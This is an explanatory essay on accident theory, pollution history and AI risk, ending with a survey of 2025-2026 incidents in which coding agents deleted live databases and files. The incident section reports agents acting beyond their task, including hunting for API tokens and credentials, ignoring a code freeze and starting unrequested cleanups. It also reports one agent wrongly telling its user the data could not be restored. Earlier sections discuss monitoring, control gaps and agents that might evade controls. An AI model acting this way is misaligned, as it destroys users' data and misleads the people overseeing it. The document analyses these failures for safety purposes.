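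In 1981 Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American plants within five years. The lack of a worse meltdown weakens the case that trying harder cannot help, though it doesn't refute his prediction, which included near accidents.

The best evidence for Perrow's theory concerns nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared it with high-reliability theory using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Organisations there often failed to learn from accidents because their own interests interfered. Sagan later argued that backup devices can do more harm than good. Perrow also cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in petroleum plants and supported his theory.

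Normal accident theory covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. Perrow concedes that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the Challenger disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were avoidable and not truly system accidents. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he questions whether it fits even Perrow's main example.

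The history of the memos gives good reason to doubt that the accident was inevitable. Perrow called it unforeseeable, yet he also described Michelson's report, which had predicted it, as "remarkably prescient", and the earlier incident at Davis-Besse had been very similar. Perrow can reply that the report stands out only in hindsight, among thousands of warnings about things that never happened. Finding the right warning is hard, but that makes the accident difficult to prevent rather than inevitable.

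### Accidents as failures of control

The systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same kinds of accident as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage the systems involved safely, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society. In her account, a system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints, and an accident happens when the controls meant to keep it there are inadequate. This can happen even if every part works as designed.

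A valve failed at Three Mile Island, and a working backup valve was in place, but the operators lacked a true reading of the first valve. Leveson's approach therefore suggests a specific repair, a signal that shows the valve's position, whereas Perrow's suggests a different kind of reactor. A weakness of Leveson's theory is that almost any accident can be attributed to inadequate control afterward, so accidents alone can hardly refute it. A better test is whether it helps people find dangers beforehand.

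Researchers have begun to try this with AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use Leveson's accident model, STAMP, and the method based on it, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then draws who controls what and looks for actions that could be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues group the causes of lost control by where they arise in the loop. Their groups fit both the reactor and the power grid agent that lacked a maintenance record:

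| Where control fails | Three Mile Island | The grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, actuators and delays | The light shows a command, not the valve's position | The inspection report arrives late or never |
| The controller's picture of the process | The system has too much water | The line is sound |
| The rule for choosing an action | Cut injection when the pressurizer level climbs | Load any line up to its rated limit |
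| The process itself | The valve sticks | A worn line burns out below its rated limit |

An AI system can be the controller in such a loop or the system that people are trying to control. In the second case, the human overseers are in the operators' position and know what the AI is doing only through their instruments. Barrett and colleagues work through the example of a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework covers a simple loop in everyday operation. It does not yet fully address groups of agents, or systems that modify their own training, and it does not cover alignment.

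### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to an AI coding agent working inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, checks whether a planned control system is complete on paper. The documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail but gave much less detail about who was responsible for them. They named someone who could expand the agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it and nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such people without saying so.

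STPA suggested that a valid safeguard might come too late if a warning about the agent sat in a queue or the approval process delayed the order to shut it down. The two Babcock & Wilcox memos had been delayed in much the same way.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for trouble in ordinary variation when nothing has failed. It produced four patterns:

- Safeguards weaken together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people, all under the same pressure to work faster.
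- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring still fits the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation fill the codebase, so its habitual errors become part of the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and end up confirming what it meant to do.

The last pattern closely resembles the panel light, because an agent's explanation describes the change it intended to make, just as the light showed the command sent to the valve. Either can be accurate and still mislead the reader about the result. Removing an alert that has never caught anything is also a little like the operators getting used to a hot drain pipe.

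This evidence is weaker than what the inquiry had in 1979. Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of these patterns inside a company, and they do not estimate how likely or serious each one is. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and note that other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently. They also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. The study is best read as a list of things for AI companies to check, several of which would take little effort.

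### Where the comparison fails

Neural networks are not well understood, unlike reactor physics. More than a year before the accident, Michelson worked out on paper how steam would raise the pressurizer level. Nobody can do the same kind of calculation from a neural network's weights to predict what it will do in a new situation. Anyone who claims that ordinary safety engineering is enough for AI has to account for this difference.

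FRAM assumes that technology varies little and that people supply most of the variation, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override that assumption for the AI agent. A model upgrade can also change how an agent behaves from one day to the next, whereas the physics of a reactor stays the same.

FRAM also assumes that the people and systems involved are doing their best. This assumption is suitable for analysing mistakes, but a misaligned agent might deliberately adapt its behaviour to get past the controls.

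Some remedies do not require understanding the network. A sensor on the relief valve would have shown that it was open even if nobody knew why it had stuck. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to check the files, accounts or power lines it has acted on, independently of its own report.

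## CFCs and leaded petrol: harm that built up before anyone acted

The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of their reactor for a little over two hours, while manufacturers and governments misunderstood chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, for more than forty years. No malfunction alerted them in that time, because the refrigerators and spray cans worked as intended.

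### A refrigerant that passed its safety tests

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could kill a family if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, and his colleagues found a replacement, the CFC later sold as Freon. Midgley showed the American Chemical Society in 1930 that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

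This was a fair test of what the gas would do to somebody standing near it. CFCs don't harm people nearby because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air along the length of the Atlantic, but saw no conceivable hazard in it.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. Their answer, published in *Nature* in 1974, was the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. High in that layer, the ultraviolet is strong enough to break a CFC apart:

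- CFC + ultraviolet light → chlorine atom (Cl) + the rest of the molecule
- Cl + ozone (O₃) → ClO + O₂
- ClO + oxygen atom (O) → Cl + O₂

The last two steps add up to O₃ + O → 2 O₂. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. A gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can therefore do significant damage to the ozone layer.

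The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Their use in refrigeration, foam and cleaning kept growing, partly because the theory predicted an ozone loss of only a few percent over many decades and nobody had yet measured any.

### The ozone hole and the satellite readings

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. The loss was much faster than expected from the CFC chemistry published in 1974, and it occurred at a different height and over a single continent.

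The explanation lay in reactions that the theory had left out. As *Time-varying trends from Arctic ozonesonde time series in the years 1994–2022* explains, most chlorine in the stratosphere soon ends up in two stable compounds that do not destroy ozone. During the polar winter, a ring of wind isolates the air over the pole, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form. The stable compounds react on the cloud particles and release their chlorine, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring. Free oxygen atoms are scarce under the low polar sun, so the last step of Molina and Rowland's cycle rarely happens there. Instead, two ClO molecules join, and sunlight splits the pair, freeing the chlorine.

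Molina and Rowland identified the right danger but missed its worst form. Their omission resembles the one at Castle Bravo, where the designers left lithium-7 out of their yield forecast, but in this case the missing reactions made an existing warning too mild.

According to the NASA scientists who handled the satellite data, their software flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units (100 units is a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level) because nobody expected ozone to fall so low, but it kept the flagged readings. This contradicts a popular story that the satellite saw the hole years earlier and the software threw the readings away as errors. In 1984 the team noticed a cluster of flags over Antarctica from October 1983. Although they compared the readings with values from the ground instrument at the South Pole, which wrongly showed normal ozone, they decided that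 the low readings were probably real. They submitted a paper to a conference planned for August 1985, but Farman's group published first.

The flag therefore caused a delay but did not destroy the evidence. The officers at Bikini had been just as unsure whether to trust the off-scale radiation monitor on Rongerik. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had also reported low ozone over another Antarctic station in 1984, but his report had little effect.

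### The treaty and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, little more than two years after the British paper and before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and substitutes were within reach. The original treaty only required countries to halve CFC production, but later amendments required them to phase it out.

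Every country has since ratified it. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, and the next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with a peak area of 10.5 million square miles. The 2026 hole was large because an unusually strong ring of polar wind had enlarged the cold region, not because ozone-depleting chemicals had returned. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if those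 chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

Scientists have also pushed back their estimate of when the ozone layer will recover. In 2006 they expected ozone-depleting chlorine to fall to its pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this to take until 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the change comes from better models and part from emissions that nobody had allowed for. The treaty's negotiators had exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. At the time industry assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak, according to the Swiss government. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 3.6 percent and calculates that this rate could delay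 recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). Governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well.

### Leaded petrol, where the warning came first

Midgley had an earlier success at General Motors in 1921, when he found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped petrol engines from knocking. People already knew that lead was poisonous. Drinks contaminated with it had sickened people across western Europe in the 17th and 18th centuries.

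The new additive soon harmed the workers who made it. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, 80 percent of those affected had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in a speech that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He told a federal hearing the following month that 999 doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognise a mild case in somebody who had inhaled the lead. Mielke (2018) quotes both the speech and the testimony in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Production resumed after a brief pause, and by 1950 leaded petrol was almost universal.

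The manufacturers of leaded petrol did not know what low doses of lead did, because, as Mielke points out, nobody before the 1940s could measure small enough quantities to find out. But they knew that the substance had killed workers and that a competent scientist expected it to harm the public. They could have kept it off the market until someone had established the effects of low doses. A CFC manufacturer in 1930 could have foreseen the harm only by guessing at chemistry that nobody had worked out.

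Regulators acted slowly even after the evidence improved. The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in 1972, and the official who drafted it struggled to find scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The first large cut came instead because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new American cars needed from 1975 to clean up other exhaust gases.

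Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's speech. In *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025), Chen, Gazze and colleagues report that engines had released more than nine million tonnes of lead by then. They conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's people had enough lead in their blood to trigger action by today's standards. Lead can lower children's intelligence and contributes to heart disease in adults. Much of the lead from petrol is still in the soil, and wind lifts it back into the air. It accounts for some 30 to 40 percent of the airborne lead in London.

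### Why pollution is hard to stop in time

In both cases the harm came from emissions that accumulated from many sources. People could have turned off any one source at any time, but no single spray can or car did measurable harm, so nobody had a reason to.

A simple model shows why noticing late is so costly. Let S be the amount of a gas in the air, E the amount that people release each year and T its average lifetime in years. Then

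yearly change in S = E − S ÷ T

The most common CFC stays in the air for about 100 years on average. Suppose factories release one unit a year for 40 years, which leaves about 33 units in the air. If the factories then halve their releases, 0.5 units enter each year and only 0.33 leave, so the total keeps rising towards 50. The cut in the original Montreal Protocol would likewise have let CFCs keep building up. If the factories instead stop altogether, about 61 percent of the gas is still in the air 50 years later.

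In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit Collingridge's account well, but leaded petrol fits only the later half of it. In 1925 the warning was in *The New York Times*, relatively few cars depended on the additive, and production had already paused. People had both the information and the control to prevent the harm, but they did not use them. Better forecasting would not have solved that problem, because a correct forecast already existed.

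### Critch and Russell's taxonomy

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, apply similar distinctions to AI. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies by asking who was accountable and what they expected. Their last two categories, weaponisation by criminals and by states, are mostly misuse. The other four cover harm that nobody set out to cause:

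| Type | What the creators expected | Example story |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Automated companies use up resources people need |
| Bigger than expected | No major effect on society | An advice bot leads groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | A major effect, without substantial risk | An email assistant makes its users distrust each other |
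| Wilful indifference | Harm, as an acceptable side effect | A company ignores staff who warn that its product hurts users |

The advice bot is close to a mistake in the sense used here. It does well in a six-month trial with individual users, then becomes far more popular than its makers expected. It often suggests that users get some distance from whatever is stressing them. When several friends get this advice at once, they take it more seriously, and many leave work or college together. Each copy of the bot gives reasonable advice but has no information about what other copies are telling the user's friends. Critch and Russell suggest that AI systems should account for how many copies are running. Sending one person to Central Park for lunch helps that person, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park.

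The email assistant has a different fault. It learns from whether users send the replies it suggests, and users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about offending people, so it learns to make them nervous. More information about the world would not fix this, because the training causes it. The fault would probably count as misalignment under the DeepMind test of intrinsic reasons.

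CFCs began in the "worse than expected" category, since their makers wanted a huge market and foresaw no harm. Leaded petrol was much closer to wilful indifference from 1925. A product can also change category as people learn more about the harm it does. Companies selling CFCs in 1960 had no warning, but those fighting restrictions in 1980 had read Molina and Rowland's work on ozone depletion.

### The automated companies

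Critch and Russell's most ambitious story concerns structural risk, or harm that no single participant could have prevented. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had argued in Lawfare in 2019 that analysts who looked only for misuse and accidents would overlook such harm.

In the story, competing firms sell software that helps managers run their companies, and managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that automate fully negotiate and deliver faster, so they prefer to trade with each other, and companies that keep people in charge lose business. Goods become cheaper and living standards rise. Eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing can supply all of one another's needs. Critch and Russell call this a "production web".

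The companies' software learned its goals by imitating human executives, and it pursues a vague mixture of profit, size and status. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their boards are unsure whether they still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer do, people rely on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies go on to deplete farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air. In the best outcome, people eventually manage to shut them down, but decades of hardship follow.

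Several steps here resemble the history of pollution. The benefits come early, the harm builds gradually, and a company that slows down alone just loses business to the others. Critch and Russell compare the companies to the oil industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate. A small real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though people were able to reverse most of the damage.

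The ending is the least convincing part because it requires governments to fail for years while land and water visibly run out. The Montreal Protocol shows that rival governments can act together on a shared danger, but the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. Few companies were involved, substitutes existed, and anyone with the right instrument could check compliance by sampling the air. Scientists later detected unreported production of the banned gas CFC-11 this way. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra emissions had done very little damage by then, though continued use could have delayed recovery by about two years.

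There is no equivalent of an air sample for the combined effect of thousands of AI systems. Critch and Russell propose regular reports on how companies use computing power and communications, and an institution to monitor that use across all companies. These could reveal growth that no single company would notice, but they would indicate harm much less directly than chlorine levels indicate ozone loss.

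### Whether "accident" is the right word

The lead companies poisoned children without wanting to. The AI researcher David Krueger objects to calling this kind of harm an accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to release dangerous systems because they profit while others bear the risk. He thinks calling the outcome an accident excuses people who should have known better, and calling it misuse wrongly suggests a villain.

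Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time, such as a driver who closes his eyes for a dare and accidentally hits a shop. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, added that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural," not "accident," sounded as if nobody had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when competition pushes them to be less careful.

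Byrnes is right about the word "accident". In engineering, it means an unwanted loss, and investigators routinely ask who could have prevented it. Other fields use the word differently, though, and one commenter noted that road safety specialists are dropping it because it sounds like an excuse.

Krueger is right about the pair of categories, and Byrnes came to agree, giving his own counterexample of a war in which AI systems on both sides obey their generals and humanity dies in the crossfire. Krueger also made the stronger point that a known side effect is not an accident, and the definition used here has to reflect that. If a manufacturer is sure its product will poison people and sells it anyway, it makes little difference that poisoning them was not the aim.

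A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, offers a better scale, borrowed from law. The scale runs from intended harm to side effects that someone knows will happen, recklessness (knowing there is a chance of harm), negligence (failing to know what one should have known) and accidents nobody could have been expected to foresee. The use of CFCs before 1974 belongs at the accident end, while the use of leaded petrol after the Bayway deaths was at least reckless.

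The scale is harder to apply to AI because many of the warnings are still hypothetical. A company that releases something like the advice bot now could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger, since Critch and Russell described it in 2023. But researchers have imagined many AI disasters, and a developer cannot treat each of them as seriously as the deaths of five refinery workers. The case for calling a developer reckless becomes much stronger once its own tests or staff have found the problem.

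## Coding agents that deleted live data, 2025 to 2026

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, can do damage before anyone has read what they are doing, whereas lead from petrol built up over decades, which gave people time to act on the warnings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and customer records. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

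### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, it found a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software.

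To do this it needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete disks.

The agent then sent Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with the token and the volume's identifier. The identifier was a string of letters and digits that didn't show that the volume held the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because there was no step between the wrong command and the loss at which the deletion could have been stopped.

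When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems produce such confessions from patterns in text, and that agents sometimes say what will appease the user. The confession is therefore weak evidence of what went on inside the agent at the time. The guess is at least consistent with the task, which gave the agent no reason to delete anything outside staging.

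People make this mistake too. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer described in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) how they had found two conflicting volumes, deleted one with the same command and then realised it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that volumes deleted through the company's website dashboard can be recovered for 48 hours, but that the command deletes them immediately and permanently. So Railway's staff knew about the gap in the safeguard. Crane apparently did not, and neither did the agent, which hadn't read the documentation containing the warning.

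### Why the backups seemed to be gone

Deleting the volume also deleted all its backups, as Railway's documentation said it would, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had an account in its database.

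More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. On 27 April Crane announced that the recovery had succeeded, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the command had set off a chain of deletions that made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

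PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about three days, and the recovery came too late to help the rental firms on Saturday. By then, Crane's post had drawn wide attention. The thread about the earlier deletion reports no recovery, only the employee's statement that the deletion was permanent, so it is unclear how much help an ordinary customer could have expected.

Crane says that every Railway token has full power over everything. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane's complaint still seems partly right, because these limits control where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the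 live site's domains could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

### Three other deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells online programming tools. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

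The second case involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026. A day later, during a cleanup task, the model deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) attributes the deletion to a sub-agent, a helper handling part of the main agent's work. The sub-agent misread $HOME, a variable that stands for the location of the user's personal files, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the deletion partway.

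OpenAI found the same pattern in a handful of reports. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent, Codex, as saying that the model tries to redefine $HOME as a temporary directory and then mistakenly deletes the real home directory. This mistake is easy to make because $HOME still points to the user's own files if the new definition has not taken effect when the deletion runs.

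Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had made the same mistake in December 2025, when it deleted most of the data on a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then "~/", the shorthand for the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of the log.

The third case, in September 2026, also involved Claude Code, which deleted 48,000 files from a developer's computer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that this took 103 seconds. At that rate, a developer who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to a junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. A program that empties the link can empty the real folder behind it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the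 agent then told the developer it had broken something.

| Case | Missing fact | Permission | Speed | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The database still held live records | Write access to the live database | Seconds, by the agent's account | Yes, though the agent said otherwise |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The volume held the live database | A token with access to the whole account | 9 seconds | Not by the customer; Railway restored it in about three days |
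| Shumer's Mac, July 2026 | The path led to the real home directory | Freedom to delete the user's personal files | The user stopped it partway | Apparently not |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Some folders were links to other folders | Freedom to run commands on the computer | 103 seconds | Unclear |

In each case the agent did not know what a name referred to. The agents knew how to delete things, but even a more skilled programmer would have had to look up which database an identifier belonged to. These facts were much easier to find than the behaviour of lithium-7 was in 1954. An agent can print a path before deleting it, or check in Railway which service uses a volume.

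*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 also mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two more cases. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live database when GPT-5.6 Sol ran tests that clear the tables. The model completed a task correctly for another developer, Joey Kudish, but then began an unrequested cleanup and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent. Shah and colleagues had warned of this kind of information loss between nested tasks.

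### Ignorance and disobedience

Some of these owners say that the agent disobeyed them as well as getting a fact wrong, and better information would fix only the factual error.

The Replit incident is the clearest case of disobedience. The agent had Lemkin's instruction to make no changes, so missing information did not cause the breach. The agent believed the database was empty, which might explain why it thought the command was harmless, but not why it ran any command during a freeze.

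Whether the PocketOS agent broke its rules is harder to judge. In its account of the deletion, the agent cited a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. Another rule, written in capitals, told it never to guess. Crane considers both rules broken, which is a fair reading, though a system that does not detect when it is guessing will have trouble following a rule against it.

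Its use of the token is more troubling because, although the agent may not have known what the token could do, its task gave it no permission to look for one. OpenAI has reported similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. When a job on a remote machine could not read its files, the model searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them across. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to look for or copy credentials.

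At least two things went wrong at PocketOS. The agent acted without asking, and it was mistaken about the volume. If it had asked first, Crane might have recognised the volume or looked it up. If its guess had been right, the company would have lost only a test disk, so the missing fact turned a fairly minor breach into a disaster. To tell whether this was a mistake or misalignment, we need to know whether the agent would have gone ahead had it known what the volume held. Its confession can't settle that. Running the same task again with the volume clearly labelled would provide better evidence.

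Product design can also make an agent look more disobedient than its model is. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in the feature that was supposed to enforce the agent's constraints.

Sottiaux called the GPT-5.6 deletions an "honest mistake". That seems accurate for the path error, but it doesn't account for the cleanup in Kudish's case, which nobody had requested. The day before Shumer lost his files, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI therefore already knew about this tendency, though perhaps not about the specific path error.

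### Whether agents check before they act

*Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. It defines blind goal-directedness as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The benchmark has 90 tasks. In some, the context makes an innocent-looking request harmful. In others, the request is ambiguous and the agent has to assume something. In the rest, the goal is contradictory or impossible.

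Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed the behaviour at an average rate of 80.8 percent. Instructions to be more careful lowered the rate, but it remained substantial. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke the behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. They also found that agents concentrated on how to carry out a task and neglected whether they should, as when an agent searches for a token before finding out what a disk contains.

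Those models are now old, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to undo their own changes while leaving the user's work alone, and reports that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier models on a test of destructive actions. But in recreated sessions from OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to treat existing work as its own, which is another false belief about files that makes deleting them seem safe.

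GPT-5.6 did not improve on this. In OpenAI's test, the model has to finish a task without overwriting changes and data that the testers have planted in its way:

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below that of GPT-5.5, but measured as failures, the figure rose by about 40%, from 0.12 to 0.17. A change in method may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI gave earlier models extra prompts urging caution and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, did worse than Sol, so capability seems to help within a model family.

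The models are much better at asking permission when a policy tells them which actions require it. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages, and 0.93 on the general confirmation test, about the same as GPT-5.2 (0.94). These tests measure whether an agent asks when a policy requires it, so they are probably less informative about cases where the agent does not realise an action is risky, such as when it mistakes a live disk for a test copy.

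The next generation seems better. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office environments. OpenAI also reports that in a test that gives the model a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is real progress on overstepping, but it is less clear how much it helps when an agent stays within its task and has the wrong path.

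### What the remedies cost

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules and was paying for the best model available. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that protection has to be built into the systems the agent acts on. According to the checking calculation, such rules also do little when the agent has not thought of the fault.

**Narrow permissions** limit what an agent can destroy, however mistaken it is. Replit responded to Lemkin's case by separating development databases from live ones, and Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived keys, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The drawback of narrow permissions is that somebody has to work out in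 advance what access each job needs. An agent with too little access stops partway through a job, and users get tired of the interruptions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how tired users give Codex more freedom. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and it has to ask before doing anything outside. Some users switch the sandbox off. A sizable minority within OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. These habits fit Sottiaux's finding that the GPT-5.6 deletions mostly happened with full access and no sandbox.

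Asking a person for **confirmation** involves someone who may know the missing fact. It works only if the agent cannot supply the confirmation itself, so Crane suggests using a text message or an email. But Railway's customers also run automatic scripts that need commands to take effect immediately, and mandatory confirmation would break those scripts. People also stop reading confirmation requests they see too often. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted the user.

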